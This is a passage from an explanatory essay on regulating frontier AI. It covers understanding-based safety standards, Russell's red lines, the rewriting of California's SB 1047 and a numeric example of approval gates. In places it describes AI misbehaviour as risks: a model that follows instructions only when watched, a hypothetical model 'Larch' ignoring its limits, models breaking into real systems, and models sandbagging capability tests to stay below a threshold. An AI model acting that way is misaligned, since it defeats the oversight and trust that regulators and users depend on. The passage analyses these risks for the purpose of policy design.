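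Their proposal includes an understanding standard because they consider a poorly understood part of a system a risk in itself. They cite the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle's booster seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing an accident, but Feynman thought those flights were little evidence that the seals were safe, because nobody fully understood the erosion.

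One suggested test uses two models that give identical answers to a chosen set of inputs. One model follows instructions, while the other follows them only when it infers that someone is paying attention. Because their answers match, the developer has to examine the models' internals to identify the deceptive one. A developer that guessed would get ten such pairs right about once in a thousand attempts. But Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on networks' internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

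The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a narrower requirement to the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023). He considered "safe" too general to enforce and suggested starting with "red lines", behaviours that nearly everyone would find unacceptable, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems would not do these things. Any system that crossed a red line would come off the market immediately, and according to Fortune (2023), Russell also wanted a fine of 10% of annual revenue.

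Russell regards red lines as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Even so, a regulator who applied them literally could already have removed several leading models from sale, because models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems in 2026.

### Whether this amounts to a ban

Critics point out that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so a regulator that enforced the requirement as written would stop frontier development. They also suspect that a regulator under pressure to approve something would settle for a substitute. It might accept a 6,000-page submission that only a company with a large compliance department could produce, or demand proof of something narrow that has little to do with catastrophes, such as that a model never uses a racial slur.

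Russell accepts that developers might have to stop. According to *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, he told reporters in 2025 that companies could meet such a requirement by not building artificial general intelligence (AGI) until they knew how to make it safe. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people in every important respect.

In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell blamed the companies for choosing a technology that nobody can make confident statements about. He imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers, and a regulator who refused to certify the birds because they kept eating passengers or dropping them in the ocean. He would rather build AI from parts that people understand, but said that systems ready to replace today's chatbots were still some distance away.

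The analogy is partly sound, because an industry's inability to meet a safety standard does not show that the standard is wrong. But regulators who rejected the birds could have approved aeroplanes instead. Nobody has yet built an understandable system that does what Larch does, so rejecting models like it would leave the public without those capabilities for an unknown time.

Other advocates want a graded standard, with a burden of evidence instead of proof, and would ask for stronger evidence where a failure would do more harm. Wasil and colleagues' limits do this to some extent, because the limit for biological weapons is a hundred times stricter than the one for an economic shock. Under a graded standard, a regulator also has to decide what a company may do when its evidence is good enough for some uses but not others.

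A strict rule could also hold back careful developers while careless ones elsewhere continue. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS, a series of international meetings between AI scientists, suggests opening global markets only to countries whose rules meet shared standards, as determined by an international audit. This would work only if the countries with the largest markets agreed to it.

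The US government briefly considered a strict standard of its own. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release such models "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The order the White House issued in June was voluntary.

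### How California's safety determination disappeared

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in February 2024. The first version required a developer to decide, before training a very large model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could make the determination only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for later changes to the model. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone create a mass-casualty weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer then had to certify the basis for its conclusion to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury.

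Under the bill, a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model in most cases. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), it first had to protect the model from theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a protocol of tests and safeguards. After training, the developer had to test the model and check again whether it could make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model with safeguards unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

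A developer could also make the determination without understanding its model, if the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than another model that already had a determination. The developer still had to predict those scores before training, which is difficult, but it did not have to explain why either model was safe.

CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible". Legislators then rewrote them several times.

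| Version of SB 1047 | What the developer had to conclude or do |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Decide whether it can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability |
| April | Make that determination only if it wants an exemption from other duties |
| June, as a committee proposed | Write a protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk |
| August, as passed | Take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |

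The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) changed "require" to "authorize" and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed eliminating the exemption. A company training a large but plainly harmless model would then have the same duties as everyone else. Some supporters of the bill thought this would raise costs without making anyone safer. The committee also wanted accredited auditors to certify compliance from 2028.

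The bill that the California Legislature passed in August required annual independent audits from 2026 and kept the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. However, "reasonable care" is a standard for a developer's conduct, so a company could take every sensible precaution and still not know whether its model was dangerous.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Legislators had removed the safety determination from the bill months before the veto.

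### One hundred models and two gates

An invented example shows what a regulator gains and loses by being strict. Suppose companies submit 100 models, five dangerous and 95 safe, but nobody knows which are which.

A procedural gate checks that each company ran the required tests and filed its reports, while an understanding gate requires each company to explain and predict its model's behaviour. In a hypothetical example, the procedural gate stops 20% of dangerous models, along with 5% of safe ones whose developers mostly failed to complete the paperwork. In the same example, the understanding gate stops 80% of dangerous models but also 60% of safe ones, because most developers cannot explain even a safe model.

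| Gate | Dangerous models passed | Safe models blocked | Share of approved models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Procedural | 4 | About 5 | 4.2% |
| Understanding | 1 | 57 | 2.6% |
| Both | 0.8 | About 59 | 2.2% |

If the gates make mistakes independently, as in the last row, a dangerous model has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of passing both. But if the model that wrongly passes the understanding gate also has perfect paperwork, one dangerous model still gets through and the procedural gate has not helped.

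The result therefore depends almost entirely on the understanding gate's error rates. The gate's benefit is also smaller than it looks, because a lottery that blocked 60% of all models would stop three of the five dangerous ones on average. The gate stops four, while blocking the same number of safe models. If its reviewers were slightly easier to fool, it might do no better than the lottery.

The understanding gate stops three more dangerous models than the procedural gate but also blocks about 52 more safe ones. It is worth using if releasing a dangerous model does at least 17 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

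| Changed assumption | How many times worse a dangerous release must be |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| The understanding gate blocks 10% of safe models, not 60% | 1.6 |
| It stops two in five dangerous models, not four | 52 |
| Only one of the 100 models is dangerous, not five | 91 |

The biggest change comes from the share of safe models that their developers cannot explain, which nobody has measured. Even a factor of 91 may be easy to accept if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but a factor of 17 is probably too high if it would only leak some customers' passwords.

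The example also treats a blocked model as worthless. Suppose the regulator instead allowed restricted sale of models that failed the understanding test, and the restrictions preserved 80% of their value and removed 90% of their danger. The loss would fall from 57 safe models to the equivalent of about 11, while the danger would rise from one dangerous model to the equivalent of 1.4. A regulator can therefore justify a stricter test if failing it has milder consequences.

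### What can follow a failure

| Consequence | What it could mean for Larch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No release | Larch may still be dangerous inside the company |
| Limited release | Only programming work that people check | Customers, or Larch, may get around the limits |
| Staged access | A hundred vetted customers first, then more | Small groups rarely reveal rare failures |
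| Closer monitoring | Staff review Larch's actions and can stop it | Some harm happens faster than people can react |
| A deadline | Six months to explain a failure or withdraw Larch | The regulator may keep extending it |
| Liability | The company pays for any harm | No company could pay for the worst catastrophes |

The regulator should choose among these according to what the company failed to explain. If the company does not know whether customers can trick Larch into writing attack software, selling only to vetted customers removes much of the danger. Vetting helps much less if the company does not know when Larch will ignore its instructions, because an honest customer could set off the failure. The regulator would then need to limit which systems Larch can reach.

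In June 2026, according to CSIS, the American government issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This was a limit of the first kind. Officials can apply such a rule without knowing anything about how a model works, but it does not protect against misuse by Americans or against the model's own mistakes.

Staged access works well for finding common failures. Suppose 100 customers each use Larch 50 times a day for 30 days, and nobody sees a serious failure in those 150,000 uses. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 50,000. If a million customers then used Larch just as often, there could be 1,000 serious failures a day. The regulator should therefore increase access in several steps, and the company needs a way to notice failures that customers do not report.

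A deadline suits a company that has made progress on an explanation. It works only if the regulator decides at the start what happens when it expires, because by then customers will depend on Larch and will object to losing it.

An early version of SB 1047 combined liability with leniency for honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly judged its model safe in good faith counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. This gave companies a reason to admit mistakes, though an error might take more than 30 days to appear. A developer that broke the law could face a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $500 million, the first penalty would be at most $50 million, a tenth of the damage the bill counted as catastrophic.

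The bill also let injured people claim damages, but a company with $10 billion in revenue could not compensate the public for $1 trillion of harm. Any disaster large enough to bankrupt the company would cost its owners everything, so they would have little extra reason to prevent one that did $1 trillion of harm.

Refusal and withdrawal work only if the company controls every copy of the model. Russell would require each copy of an openly released model to register itself and to contain code that lets the regulator shut it down, but an expert user might be able to remove that code. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan also contain no shutdown requirement, according to CSIS. The earlier SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

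### Who decides whether an explanation is good enough

The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months for one argument about one risk. About eighteen models were above the European threshold in May 2026. If each model needed a separate argument for each of four risks, and a regulator reviewed every argument once a year, the reviews would take 288 person-months a year, or 24 people working full time. The EU unit responsible had 36 staff in August, who also have to handle incidents, write guidance and investigate companies.

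Reviewers need many of the skills that AI companies hire for, and a government can rarely match the companies' pay. It could borrow experts for a few weeks at a time. Wasil and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of experts from several countries to nuclear plants, where they observe the work, read documents and interview staff. This is harder to arrange in AI, because many of the people best able to judge Larch either work for its developer's competitors or hope to work for its developer.

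An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to be lenient. Officials may also be too strict, because people will blame them if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but few will notice the benefits of a model they wrongly refuse. Drug regulators are criticized for both. Publishing the reasons for each decision would let outsiders look for either bias, though the regulator would have to leave out details that might help attackers.

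Inconsistency is easier to measure than bias. The regulator could have two teams assess some of the same submissions independently. If each team approves 40% of submissions and their decisions are unrelated, they will agree 52% of the time by chance, because 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. So if the teams agree only about half the time, a company's result depends on which team it gets, and the regulator should not refuse anyone on the basis of these assessments.

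A requirement to explain a model also favours large companies. If a good safety argument costs $20 million, that is 0.2% of revenue for Larch's maker and 20% for a rival with $100 million. A regulator could reduce this advantage by publishing examples of arguments it has accepted and paying for some of the testing. It could also exempt weaker models, but it should not exempt a dangerous model just because its maker is small.

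### Private auditors

Governments that lack reviewers can make companies hire outside ones. Illinois became the first state to require this of large AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An independent auditor must check each developer's compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would also require outside evaluation, but in June CSIS found that it was far from final approval.

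Companies will find the Illinois law hard to avoid. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the American AI market. However, the audits check compliance, so they could miss a weak argument for releasing Larch, just as audits of military safety cases missed weak arguments.

Audits also vary greatly in depth. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how deep an audit goes. They range from a time-limited examination of a company's systems to continuous checks using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. With such a scale, a regulator could demand a deeper audit for a more dangerous model, and the public could judge how much assurance a clean report provides.

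The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from Larch's maker and expects to keep the contract for five years. If failing Larch would end the contract, an honest failing grade would cost the auditor $10 million.

The regulator could recheck some audits and fine auditors that had hidden a problem. If it rechecked one audit in ten and found half of the hidden problems, an auditor that hid one would have a 5% chance of being caught. The fine would then have to exceed $200 million, more than most auditors could pay, to outweigh the $10 million. A simpler option would be for the regulator to assign auditors itself and pay them from a fee on all developers. An auditor could then fail Larch without losing money, although it might still hope for other work from the company.

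### Combining procedures with reasons

A regulator could apply procedural rules to every frontier developer and require demonstrated understanding only above a capability threshold. All developers would keep records, run standard tests, secure their models and report incidents. Once a model could, for example, carry out serious cyberattacks, its developer would also have to meet an understanding standard for each proposed use.

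Suppose Larch is above the threshold, and its maker applies to sell it for two uses: writing software that people check, and running companies' networks unsupervised. The maker has good evidence that the checks catch harmful code, so the regulator approves the first use for six months. But the maker cannot predict when Larch will ignore its limits, so the regulator refuses the second. The regulator also specifies what would reverse the refusal, such as the maker predicting Larch's rule-breaking much better than an outsider can.

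Before anyone applies, the regulator should publish the restrictions it will impose when a developer fails to show that it understands its system. An official with doubts about Larch could then impose those restrictions instead of having to choose between approving it and banning it.

In the example of the 100 models, suppose the threshold sends 20 to both gates, including four of the five dangerous ones, while the other 80 face only the procedural gate. About 1.4 dangerous models would get through, compared with 0.8 if all 100 faced both gates, but the regulator would block about 14 safe models instead of 59.

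This advantage depends on the threshold catching the dangerous models. If the 20 models included only two of the dangerous ones, about 2.7 dangerous models would get through. A model that deliberately does badly on capability tests could stay below the threshold, and so could a small model that is dangerous in only one field. Companies could also train models to score just under it. The regulator would need the power to demand an explanation for any model that worried it, which would restore some of the discretion the threshold was meant to limit.

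The rules would also have to apply before release. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during the company's own tests, and a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it. A regulator that waited for an application to sell Larch would have no say over that internal use.

Officials might also stop rejecting weak explanations, especially if politicians wanted a release to go ahead. To check for this, the agency could have an outside expert write a safety argument with several serious errors, then send it to reviewers as though a company had submitted it. If the reviewers approve it because every section is present, they are treating the explanation as another procedural requirement.
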